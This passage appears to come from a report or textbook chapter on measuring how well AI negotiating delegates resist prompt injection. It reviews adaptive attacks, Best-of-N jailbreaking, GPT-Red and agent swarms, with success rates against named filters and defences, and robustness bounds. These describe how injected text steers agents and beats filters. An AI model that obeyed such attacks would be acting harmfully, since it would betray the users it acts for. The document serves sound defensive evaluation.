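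A result of zero also has a margin of error. If 40 scenarios are a fair sample and none of them breaks, the true share of breakable scenarios could still be as high as 7% (at the 95% confidence level). With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 withstood all 10 attempts in each of the 129 browser environments, compared with 11 broken environments without them. By the same calculation, up to about 2% of similar environments could still be breakable within 10 attempts with those safeguards on.

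### How many attempts come before the first success

Researchers can also count how many attempts an attacker needs, rather than fixing the number of attempts and counting successes. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) did this with data from a public competition in which teams tried to manipulate a simulated email assistant. Each email a team submitted counted as one attempt, which succeeded if the assistant read it among other messages and then sent an unauthorised email with the right address and content. In the main phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, fewer than 1% of which succeeded.

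The organisers told the teams how the defences worked, gave feedback on each submission and did not penalise failure. The attacks were therefore adaptive, and the counts include the time that teams spent learning. For the teams that eventually succeeded, the average number of submissions before the first success depended heavily on the defence:

- about 89 against a text classifier, which is a program trained to recognise injected instructions;
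- about 159 against TaskTracker, which looks for signs in a model's internal activity that its task has changed after it reads the email;
- about 506 against a second language model that judged whether the email contained an injection.

The number of submissions teams needed varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of about 426, 519 and 948. If every team had the same small chance of success on every attempt, the standard deviation would be almost equal to the average. Against the classifier it was nearly five times the average. A few teams must have needed very many submissions, and most teams probably needed far fewer than 89. Part of the spread may come from teams that solved one level of the competition and then reused their email on the next.

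The averages also leave out every team that gave up. On the level where teams had to make an assistant running GPT-4o-mini leak a profit forecast, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the classifier succeeded, compared with 44% for TaskTracker and 32% for the judging model. When the organisers combined all the defences, 17% succeeded. An average of 506 submissions therefore describes only the teams that succeeded, and the number for a typical team would be higher. If some teams could never have succeeded, the average over all teams would be infinite.

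For this reason, Abdelnabi and colleagues report both the share of teams that succeed and the effort of those that do. A seller needs both figures too. Two defences might each stop 60% of buyers, but if the remaining buyers need 5 messages against one and 500 against the other, the second gives her much more time to notice the attack. Anthropic similarly notes that attackers in its own tests can try again without consequence, while in real use every further attempt increases the chance that someone detects the attack. However, an attacker with software to write the messages could easily make 500 attempts if nobody were watching.

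### Power laws in repeated sampling

In 2024, researchers began to study how q(k) grows over very large numbers of attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested requests that language models normally refuse, sending each one up to 10,000 times with small random changes until the model complied. This succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but the shape of q(k) is still of interest.

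Hughes and colleagues found that success followed a power law, roughly

−ln q(k) = a × k^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants that differ between models. When q(k) is close to 1, the left-hand side is nearly equal to the share of requests that the attacker has not yet broken. If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut the left-hand side in half. The attacker keeps gaining, but each further gain costs him far more attempts than the last. With independent attempts of equal difficulty, the unbroken share would instead shrink exponentially and soon become negligible.

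A power law across many requests seems surprising, because the chance that any single request withstands every attempt should fall exponentially as attempts are repeated. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the power law by variation in difficulty. The easy requests break early, so those that remain are increasingly the hard ones. If attempts on enough of the requests have a probability of success close to zero, the share left unbroken declines slowly, even though the decline for each request is exponential.

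Suppose the probability p that an attempt succeeds is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across cases. The share of cases still unbroken after k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^k, which equals 1/(k + 1). This share is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. It follows a power law only because it averages over cases with different values of p.

### Predicting q(k) beyond the attempts tested

Curves that agree over the tested range can diverge beyond it. The table below extends the Opus 4.5 figures in three ways. The first column assumes that 37% of cases never fail. The second assumes that each attempt in those cases has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The third is a power law drawn through the reported results at 10 and 100 attempts.

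| Attempts | Reported | 37% never fail | 37% rarely fail | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 34% | 34% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | | 63% | 67% | 82% |
| 10,000 | | 63% | 86% | 92% |

The power law fits the first result less well than the other two do, but there is not enough data to choose between those two. If a seller expects 10,000 attempts, the delegate could hold in 37% of cases or in 14%, and only more testing would show which.

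Some conclusions do follow without choosing a curve. If the same attacker gets more attempts, q(k) cannot fall, so a tested value is a lower limit for every larger k. There is also an upper limit if the attacker does not learn and keeps drawing attacks from the same source. Treat each block of m tested attempts as one large attempt. Then for any k larger than m,

q(k) ≤ 1 − (1 − q(m))^(k/m).

For Opus 5, which had q(15) = 2.0% on the fixed benchmark, this puts q(150) between 2.0% and 18%, and q(1,500) between 2.0% and 87%. The range is fairly wide after a tenfold extrapolation and almost uninformative after a hundredfold one. The benchmark has only about 40 attacks per scenario, so an attacker who wanted 1,500 different ones would have to get them elsewhere.

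Researchers can narrow the range by estimating how likely each query is to produce an unwanted response, as well as recording whether it does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated this probability for each query in a small test, even where it was far too low for the response to appear in a handful of tries. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of queries grew. By extending this trend, the researchers could forecast failures among up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

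This method suits a seller who wants to know what will happen when her delegate handles a million ordinary conversations instead of a thousand. The forecast depends on the later queries coming from the same distribution as the tested ones. A developer can arrange this when sampling from a known source, and it may be roughly true of a large group of customers. But when a buyer adapts to the delegate's replies, the distribution of his queries changes after every message.

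## Testing against attackers that adapt

A static benchmark is a fixed set of attacks written before anyone knew which system it would test. An adaptive attacker designs or revises its attacks in response to the defence it faces. A buyer who reads the delegate's reply before writing his next message is adaptive. A seller who relies on a static benchmark is therefore testing her delegate against a weaker opponent than it will probably meet.

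### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers learned to test against attackers that adapt by studying programs that label images. A very slight change to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make such a program mislabel it. An attacker usually finds the change by calculating a gradient, which shows how the program's output responds to each pixel. Many proposed defences stopped this attack, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that some of them had only spoiled the calculation. Pictures that fooled the program still existed, and an attacker could find them another way. The three researchers got past seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year.

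Inventors of defences also ran adaptive attacks on their own work, but these tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose inventors had tried to test them adaptively. No single strategy would have broken all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because they must be carefully tuned to each defence. Automated attackers of language models have since cast doubt on that conclusion. Testing one's own defence is still difficult, because a seller who attacks her own delegate will mostly try tricks she has already thought of and probably guarded against.

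### What makes a test adaptive

An adaptive test has five ingredients:

- The attacker knows how the defence works. Security researchers usually assume this, because a defence that depends on keeping its design secret fails once the secret is out.
- The attacker gets feedback. At a minimum it learns whether each attempt succeeded, and it may also see the system's replies and actions.
- The attacker's objective fits the defence. If a filter screens messages before the delegate reads them, an attack has to get past the filter and also persuade the delegate.
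- The budget of queries, time and computing power is large enough for a serious search.
- The tester says when the search stops, for example at the first success or after 800 queries. Otherwise "no attack found" could describe ten minutes' work or a month's.

It is easy to give an automated attacker the wrong objective. If it is scored only on whether it succeeded, a near miss and a hopeless attempt get the same score, so its search is little better than guessing. Testers therefore give partial credit, but an attacker can earn partial credit without getting any closer to success. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the attacker was supposed to make a model produce a certain phrase. It learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised its score but showed nothing about the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by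 hand for this reason.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences for language models. Some defences added instructions to help the model keep to its user's task, and others trained the model on examples of attacks. Others used separate filters to screen messages, or relied on checks that were supposedly hidden from the attacker.

The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient methods take the technique used against image classifiers and adapt it to text. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding those that score well. Search methods keep a pool of attacks and have a language model write variations on the most promising ones. The fourth kind relied on human attackers. For each defence, the researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work.

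Most of the 12 defences had published attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had a published rate of 2% on a static benchmark, but the search attack broke it in 96% of tasks.

The table below shows results for two models on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. The fixed attack is a single standard text included in the benchmark. The search attack could use up to 800 queries per task, and its success rate is the share of tasks in which it found at least one working attack.

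| Added defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
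| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

GPT-5 Mini has a perfect score against the fixed attack in every row, so the static benchmark could not have helped a seller choose between these defences for that model. Yet the search broke GPT-5 Mini in about half to four-fifths of tasks. The search was also quick when it worked. Counting only tasks in which it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110 across these models and two others, depending on the model and defence.

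PIGuard gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the most protection but reduced the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 74% without a defence to 39%. A filter this strict might protect a seller's limit of 110 but also block many genuine offers above it.

Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, according to the USENIX Security conference programme in the case of Nasr and colleagues. Model Armor is a Google product. In the search tests, the researchers left out designs that fix the model's plan of action before it reads any outside text. Attacks on those designs would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks, so the results are weak evidence about those designs.

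People, as a group, were even more successful than the search. More than 500 entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors the people because it pits up to several hundred of them against one run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

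### Whether adapting does more than trying again

The search attack had up to 800 tries at each task and the fixed attack had one, so repetition alone could explain part of the difference. A seller needs to know how much of the difference comes from adapting, because limiting the number of messages reduces repetition but may not be enough against a buyer who learns quickly.

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark that Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, compared an attacker's first message with 15 rounds of adaptive attack. Three language models attacked and three defended in 945 contests across 21 scenarios. The first message succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests. Within 15 rounds, the success rate rose to 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, 11.1% for GPT-5.4 and as much as 19.0% overall.

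These figures don't prove that adapting helped. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt would have a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, which is well inside the observed range. The benchmark does show that failures can be fairly common later on even when the first-message score is nearly zero.

*Adaptive Adversaries* by default gave the defending model a fresh session each time, while the attacker could read all the earlier replies. The attacker was like a buyer who returns under a new name after every refusal. A delegate that remembers the conversation might become suspicious, but it might also be easier to manipulate, because the buyer could build on things it had already said.

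Attackers succeeded least often against Opus 4.6 overall, but in one scenario they won 60% of their contests against it, compared with 7% each against GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Judging by the totals, each defender faced each scenario 15 times, so about 9 of the 26 successes against Opus came from this scenario. Jain and colleagues also found that different attackers discovered different weaknesses. Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one found alone. A delegate that withstands one adaptive attacker may therefore be vulnerable to another of similar ability.

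A better test of adaptation holds the number of queries constant. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) did this in *GPT-Red*, using tasks in which an attacker tries to make a model disobey a higher-ranking instruction. A buyer faces a similar problem when he wants the delegate to follow his message instead of its mandate. In one condition, the attacker wrote a number of independent attacks, and in the other it sent the same number one at a time, revising each based on the earlier results.

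The sequential attacker broke more tasks for the same number of queries, and its lead was largest when it had many queries. Both conditions used the same kind of language model, with no special training for the experiment, so the gain came from seeing and using the replies. The simple formula for q(k) can therefore underestimate the chance that a buyer who learns from the replies will succeed.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

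OpenAI then trained an attacker called GPT-Red, starting from its GPT-5.5 model. GPT-Red learned through self-play, attacking a varied group of models while they learned to resist it. OpenAI used many defenders because an attacker trained against only one tended to rely on a narrow range of strategies. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. All the results below come from OpenAI, which keeps GPT-Red private, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

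OpenAI recreated scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public competition described earlier, and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to submit a single attack without practice, and better when it could test its attacks on the defender first.

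This comparison seems to contradict the 29 scenarios in which people collectively beat an automated search, but the two results may measure success differently. The paper describes the human result as an average success rate, which suggests that 13% reflects how often typical human attacks worked rather than how many scenarios a large group could break. GPT-Red could also test its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting them. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

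GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained using GPT-Red's attacks, did better on a static test than on an adaptive one. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one apparent success was a grading error. When GPT-Red attacked the same kind of scenario and could adapt to GPT-5.6, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. This is a rate per attempt, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke could be higher.

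A rate below 4% is much better than earlier OpenAI models achieved, but the test used attacks by GPT-Red, which GPT-5.6 had trained against. The newer human attacks mentioned earlier sometimes succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI tested the models without the additional safeguards used in its products, so the attacks succeeded more often than they would against the products.

Other results for GPT-5.6 vary even more with the choice of attacks. It failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But on whole scenarios and classes of successful attacks that OpenAI had held out of training, its average failure rate ranged from 11% to just under 50%, although grading errors account for some of these failures. A seller who read only the 0.05% figure would be far too confident in the model.

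### Google DeepMind's swarm of attackers

By 2026 some models had nearly perfect scores on older tests. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models failed on less than 1% of attacks carried over from the Arena. They investigated whether a stronger attacker could still break such models.

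Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a strategy that worked in the past. The agents propose attacks, test them on the defending model, post notes for one another and look at the best results so far. Each agent has 20 queries per scenario, 320 in total, and the search stops early if any agent succeeds.

The test has 100 scenarios. In each, a model uses software to carry out a user's request, and the attacker controls part of the information that the software returns. The attacker tries to make the model take an unrelated action with exactly the right details, such as recording someone's blood pressure when the user has asked to book a lesson. Kurakin and colleagues made most of these actions harmless because a model might refuse a harmful one even after accepting the attacker's instructions.

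This makes the test more relevant to a seller in one way. Selling an item at 70 looks like an ordinary business decision, so her delegate's training against harmful actions may not protect her. But the scenarios don't include an explicit rule against the attacker's chosen action. A delegate with a clear instruction never to sell below 110 might be harder to manipulate.

The table below gives the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attack. The first four results columns cover only the first 150 queries, and the last covers all 320.

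| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, resisted three weaker attackers in all 100 scenarios. If these scenarios are a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that each of those attackers would succeed in at most about 3% of similar ones. But the attacker running on Argon itself succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 queries. The 3% bound accounts for chance in which scenarios were sampled, but not for the possibility of a stronger attacker.

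The weaker attackers were competent. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke a copy of itself in 83% of scenarios within 150 queries, so a tester would have had good reason to trust it as an attacker. Testing an attacker on an easier target can reveal that an attack program is broken, but it cannot show that the attacker is strong enough for a harder target.

More queries also helped the strongest attacker. Between 150 and 320 queries, the share of scenarios in which it broke Argon rose from 13% to 34%. The upper limit given earlier for an attacker who does not learn is

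1 − (1 − 0.13)^(320/150) = 26%.

The observed rate is above this limit, as expected if the agents' later attacks were better than their earlier ones. With 100 scenarios, the excess could be due to chance. Even so, a seller who had tested only 150 queries and used the formula to predict the rate at 320 would have underestimated it.

Google DeepMind ran these tests on its own models, but it had no obvious interest in showing that its newest model failed in a third of scenarios. Its comparison with rival models such as Kimi K3 deserves more caution, because its researchers chose the scenarios and designed the attacker. They tested the Gemini models without external safeguards. In a separate test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with its usual safeguards, a version of their attacker running on another model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, but it was limited to 25 queries.

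### Carrying lessons from one target to the next

A buyer who deals with many copies of the same delegate can use what he learns from one against the others. Kurakin and colleagues tested this by changing the list of strategies that the agents could consult. All results in the table below are for attacks on Gemini 3.8 Flash. The published table does not label its rows as attackers, but its figures match the main results only if the rows are attackers.

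| Strategies available | Resisted when Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked | Resisted when Gemini 4 Argon attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 35% |
| Fixed list, prepared on an older Gemini model | 73% | 34% |
| Empty list, updated after each success | 61% | 5% |

When the attackers carried lessons between scenarios, the share that the model resisted fell from 91% to 61% against the weaker attacker and from 35% to 5% against the stronger one. The old list of strategies helped the weaker attacker but made almost no difference to the stronger one, which could apparently find those strategies itself. Lessons from the current model helped the stronger attacker much more.

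The result affects how a seller should interpret a test that starts afresh in every scenario. If she uses one delegate for thousands of listings, a successful attack in one sale may help buyers in the next, and buyers can share what they find. By the end of a long series of sales, her delegate may be much easier to break than it was on average in the separate test scenarios. Restarting the delegate after each sale would erase its memory but not the buyers'.

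### When the attacker fails

Some recent studies of automated attacks report low success rates. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested two well-known attack methods on 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. One method used gradients, and the other had a language model propose and refine attacks. With GPT-5 as the attacker, the second method succeeded about 4.5% of the time against GPT-5. The researchers work at ETH Zurich and did not develop the models they tested.

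However, their results also show several ways a weak attacker can produce a low success rate. Replacing GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5 Mini as the attacker made only a moderate difference when each attack was for a specific task. When a single attack had to work across many tasks, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% with GPT-5 as the attacker to 0.4% with GPT-5 Mini. In that case, testing only with GPT-5 Mini would have made GPT-5 look more than ten times as robust.

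The attacker may also refuse to attack, because developers train language models to avoid helping with harmful activities. About 47% of GPT-5 Mini's searches initially ended with an empty text or a refusal instead of an attack. Some outputs warned the target that they contained a malicious instruction. Changes to the attacker's instructions and scoring reduced these failures to about 23%. A tester who counted refusals as successful defences would overestimate the target's robustness.

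On Qwen3-4B, the gradient method did no better than a version that chose its changes at random. Attacks developed with the gradient method on Qwen succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are good evidence that this method works poorly, but much weaker evidence that the two models resist manipulation in general.

The reported rates also depend on how successes are counted. The 4.5% and 4.7% rates are averages over repeated trials of the attacks that each search produced. After four separate searches, task-specific attacks had worked at least once in about 14% of the 80 pairs, and attacks meant to work across many tasks had worked at least once in 30%. Nasr and colleagues reported 75% for GPT-5 Mini on a different selection of AgentDojo tasks, but they allowed up to 800 queries and counted a task as broken if any of them succeeded. The defending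 models also differed, so the gap between 4.5% and 75% doesn't measure a difference in robustness.

A failed attack is most informative when the attacker is known to be strong and has a large budget. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence does not prove it secure.

### What a real counterpart can see

One objection to adaptive tests is that they give the attacker too much help. GPT-Red sometimes had access to everything the defending model did after reading an attack, and often to the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. The agents in the Google DeepMind study received partial credit for attacks that nearly worked. Someone bargaining with a seller's delegate normally sees only the delegate's messages.

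Several results support the objection. When Kurakin and colleagues let attackers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash read the defending model's private reasoning, the share of scenarios the attackers broke rose from 0% to 8% when Gemini 4 Argon was defending and from 27% to 39% when Gemini 3.8 Flash was. Nasr and colleagues' search broke a Llama model protected by the MELON defence in 76% of tasks without information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

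But withholding this information did not make the defences strong. A rate of 76% is high, and human participants in a competition run by the same researchers beat every challenge without knowing which defences were in place. The strength of the attacker mattered more than access to private reasoning. With the reasoning hidden, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 27% of scenarios when the target was also Gemini 3.8 Flash, while Argon broke 66% against the same target.

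A buyer may also have better feedback than the objection assumes. He sees the price, so he knows immediately whether he has succeeded. He can practise on a copy or simulation of the delegate, as GPT-Red did before attacking a real vending-machine agent. If the delegate makes counteroffers, they give him something like the partial credit in an automated test. When its asking price falls from 118 to 114 after one message but stays at 118 after another, he learns which approach to develop.

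A seller can reduce this feedback by having her delegate answer every offer below 110 with the same refusal. The buyer would then learn only that his last message had failed, but the delegate would be less able to explore other terms that might suit both sides. If she wants it to negotiate freely, she should test it against an attacker who sees every reply and counteroffer a buyer would see.

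## Worst-case robustness, over all messages and within a search budget

An adaptive test measures how well the delegate holds up against one attacker. A seller would also like assurance against buyers who use methods her testers never thought of. She could ask whether any message would break the delegate, or how likely a buyer with limited resources is to find such a message. A delegate can do badly on the first question and still do well on the second if the messages that break it are hard to find.

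### Three measures of failure

As before, D is a distribution of messages, and h(x) is the probability that the delegate holds when it receives the message x. Let f(x) = 1 − h(x) be the probability that it fails. Let S be the set of messages the buyer could send, and let B be his search budget, which covers the queries, time, money, skill and access he can spend on looking for a manipulation. Then:

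- average failure = E[f(x)], with x drawn from D;
- strict worst-case failure = the maximum of f(x) over every x in S;
- worst-case failure within the budget = the maximum, over every search strategy that costs at most B, of the probability that the strategy makes the delegate fail.

A delegate passes the strict test only if its strict worst-case failure is zero. For programs that label images, *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) treats average-case robustness as a probability and worst-case robustness as only whether that probability is below one. A delegate that holds against 99.9999% of messages therefore fails the strict test, just as one that holds against 10% does.

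The budgeted measure must also require a search strategy to start from what the buyer actually knows. Otherwise, if some message always breaks the delegate, a strategy could send that message immediately, using a single query, and the budgeted measure would equal the strict one for any budget. The probability of success is an average over the many possible delegates that fit the buyer's knowledge. He must use part of B to learn anything more about this particular delegate.

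The table below gives the three measures for the two delegates from the opening example, each of which held against 99 of 100 test messages. The buyer knows the 100 messages but not which one works, and he never sends the same one twice.

| Delegate | Average failure | Strict worst case | Within 10 tries | Within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of the time, whatever the message | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
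| Always fails on one of the 100 messages | 1% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

With 10 tries, the buyer does about equally well against both delegates, although their strict worst cases are 1% and 100%.

If a buyer can send the real delegate only one message, average failure is the lowest of the three measures and the strict worst case is the highest, provided that S includes every message in D and the buyer could draw his message from D. The average equals the strict worst case if every message is equally likely to work. The budgeted measure equals the strict one if the buyer already knows the best message or can identify it by rehearsing. The order can change if he can send the real delegate several messages. The first delegate, for example, has a 1% chance of failing on any single message but a 63% chance of failing within 100 tries. To restore the order, x has to stand for the buyer's whole plan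 of messages and responses.

### Guarantees for small changes to images

The usual definition of worst-case robustness in machine learning comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked developers to choose the program's internal settings θ so as to minimise

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum is over every permitted change δ.

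Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, and L is the loss, a score that rises as the program's answer gets worse. The attacker can only make changes too small to alter what a person sees, such as changing each pixel's value by at most a fixed small amount. For each picture, the attacker picks the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for settings that keep the resulting loss low.

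This min-max definition still contains an average, because it takes the worst change to each picture and then averages over the pictures. For a seller, listings correspond to pictures and messages to changes. The share of scenarios that an attacker breaks at least once roughly estimates the same quantity, but it is usually too low because attackers don't always find the most damaging message.

The true maximum loss is hard to calculate for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by following the gradient from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures, and reached similar losses with no outliers. This suggested that other attackers who rely on gradients would do little better, but the researchers acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks correctly labelled 46% of small photographs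 and over 89% of handwritten digits.

Certified robustness replaces such evidence with a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to a picture many times, have a program label every noisy copy, and return the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading label has a probability of at least p_A, and every other label has a probability of at most p_B. Then no change smaller than

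R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the centre, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, R is 0.64.

The proof works because a slight change to a picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a label with a clear lead in one must also lead in the other. Cohen and colleagues get a worst-case guarantee from an average over random inputs. A seller would like to get the same kind of guarantee from her benchmark score.

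The guarantee covers only small changes. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel completely or 100 pixels by a tenth of their range. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct label for 49% of pictures against changes of size 0.5, but only 12% against changes of size 3. They estimated the probabilities from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

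### Why language lacks a set of small changes

This method depends on a measure of distance between inputs. Two pictures that differ only slightly at each pixel show the same thing, but adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and two paragraphs with almost no words in common can express the same request. A buyer can also write whatever he likes, so he doesn't need to start from an innocent message and change it slightly.

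A seller's problem is simpler than labelling images in one respect: a delegate with a fixed mandate should refuse to sell below 110 whatever it reads, whereas the correct label depends on the picture. The seller can therefore let S be every text that fits into the delegate's input, without deciding which changes preserve meaning. If her mandate allows a lower price on good evidence, she also has to distinguish honest evidence from deception, which is much harder.

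Worst-case robustness is hard to establish because S is enormous and the delegate's response to one text doesn't prove how it will respond to another. Checking every input exactly is infeasible at this scale. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that exact methods had not scaled past networks with about 100,000 internal units, even for small changes to images. A separate program that blocks any sale below 110 could guarantee the limit without certifying the model.

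### Whether a message that works must exist

If S contains every text, there are theoretical reasons to expect that some message will break the delegate. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of an ill-behaved source of text, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

The weight α applies before the model has read anything. In a seller's delegate, P₊ might be a firm bargainer and P₋ a bargainer who gives way. Sentences that P₋ would be more likely to write increase its weight, much as a reader who recognises a style becomes more confident about who the writer is. If a sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds by at least β on average, then there is a message of about

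(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋. The smaller ε is, the closer the match.

Suppose β is 1 and ε is 0.1. If the weak bargainer starts with a weight of one in a million, about 18 sentences are enough. If training makes that weight a thousand times smaller, or one in a billion, about 25 are enough, which is only seven more.

Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to situations closer to a delegate's. When a model starts with instructions to behave well, the message length that is sure to be enough grows in proportion to the length of the instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals strengthen P₊, so the user must write more in total. Generating n replies and keeping the best one adds only ln(n)/β sentences to the required message.

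They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, a 2023 model. To stand in for P₋, they trained a copy of the model to behave badly, then fed the copy's sentences to the original. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the number that the fitted values of α and β predicted. A protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence.

According to the abstract, within this framework, for any behaviour the model has some probability of showing, there are prompts that can trigger it. The theorem needs stronger assumptions than this summary suggests. Anyone can split a model's output into a better part, P₊, and a worse part, P₋, but the theorem also requires P₋ to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from P₊ however long the text becomes.

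A delegate that gives way at random 1% of the time, whatever message it reads, does not meet these requirements. If it contained, with weight α, a bargainer who always gave way, its probability of giving way n times in a row could never fall below α. But this delegate's probability is 0.01^n, which is one in 10^20 for ten in a row.

The theorem also treats the buyer's words and the delegate's words as parts of one text, but a model that has learned to treat a buyer as an opponent might not bargain weakly just because he does. The experiments used a copy trained to behave badly, because the researchers could not extract the real P₋, and they measured the tone of the next sentence rather than actions such as a sale. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that better-behaved models need longer prompts under their theory, so limiting message length could offer some protection.

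A later result does not rely on the mixture. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that for any given output of a GPT-style transformer, the design behind most large language models, some input produces it. This holds for almost every possible setting of the model's parameters, so we should not expect ordinary safety training to prevent it. Intuitively, each layer adds a correction of limited size to its input, so if the input can take any value, however large, some input will offset the correction and produce the desired output.

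But these inputs are lists of real numbers, and text can produce only finitely many of them. The input that would make a delegate sell at 70 may not correspond to any text a buyer could type. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that even when an input exists, finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation or information.

Screening messages before the delegate reads them is an obvious remedy, but it has theoretical limits too. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) concludes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters for harmful prompts and harmful outputs face significant computational barriers. Those results concern harmful content in general, but recognising a price below 110 is easy.

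### One fatal string among 10^100

Suppose a delegate keeps its commitment under every message except one string of 20 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20 = 10^100 strings of that length. The delegate's strict worst-case failure is still 100%.

A buyer who tries k different strings without any clues has a k in 10^100 chance of finding the fatal one. If he tried a billion strings a second for a billion years, he would try about 3 × 10^25 strings and have a 3 in 10^75 chance of success. A seller can safely rely on the delegate against this buyer. Yet it fails the strict test, as does a delegate that agrees to any polite request, so failing the test is weak evidence that a commitment is worthless.

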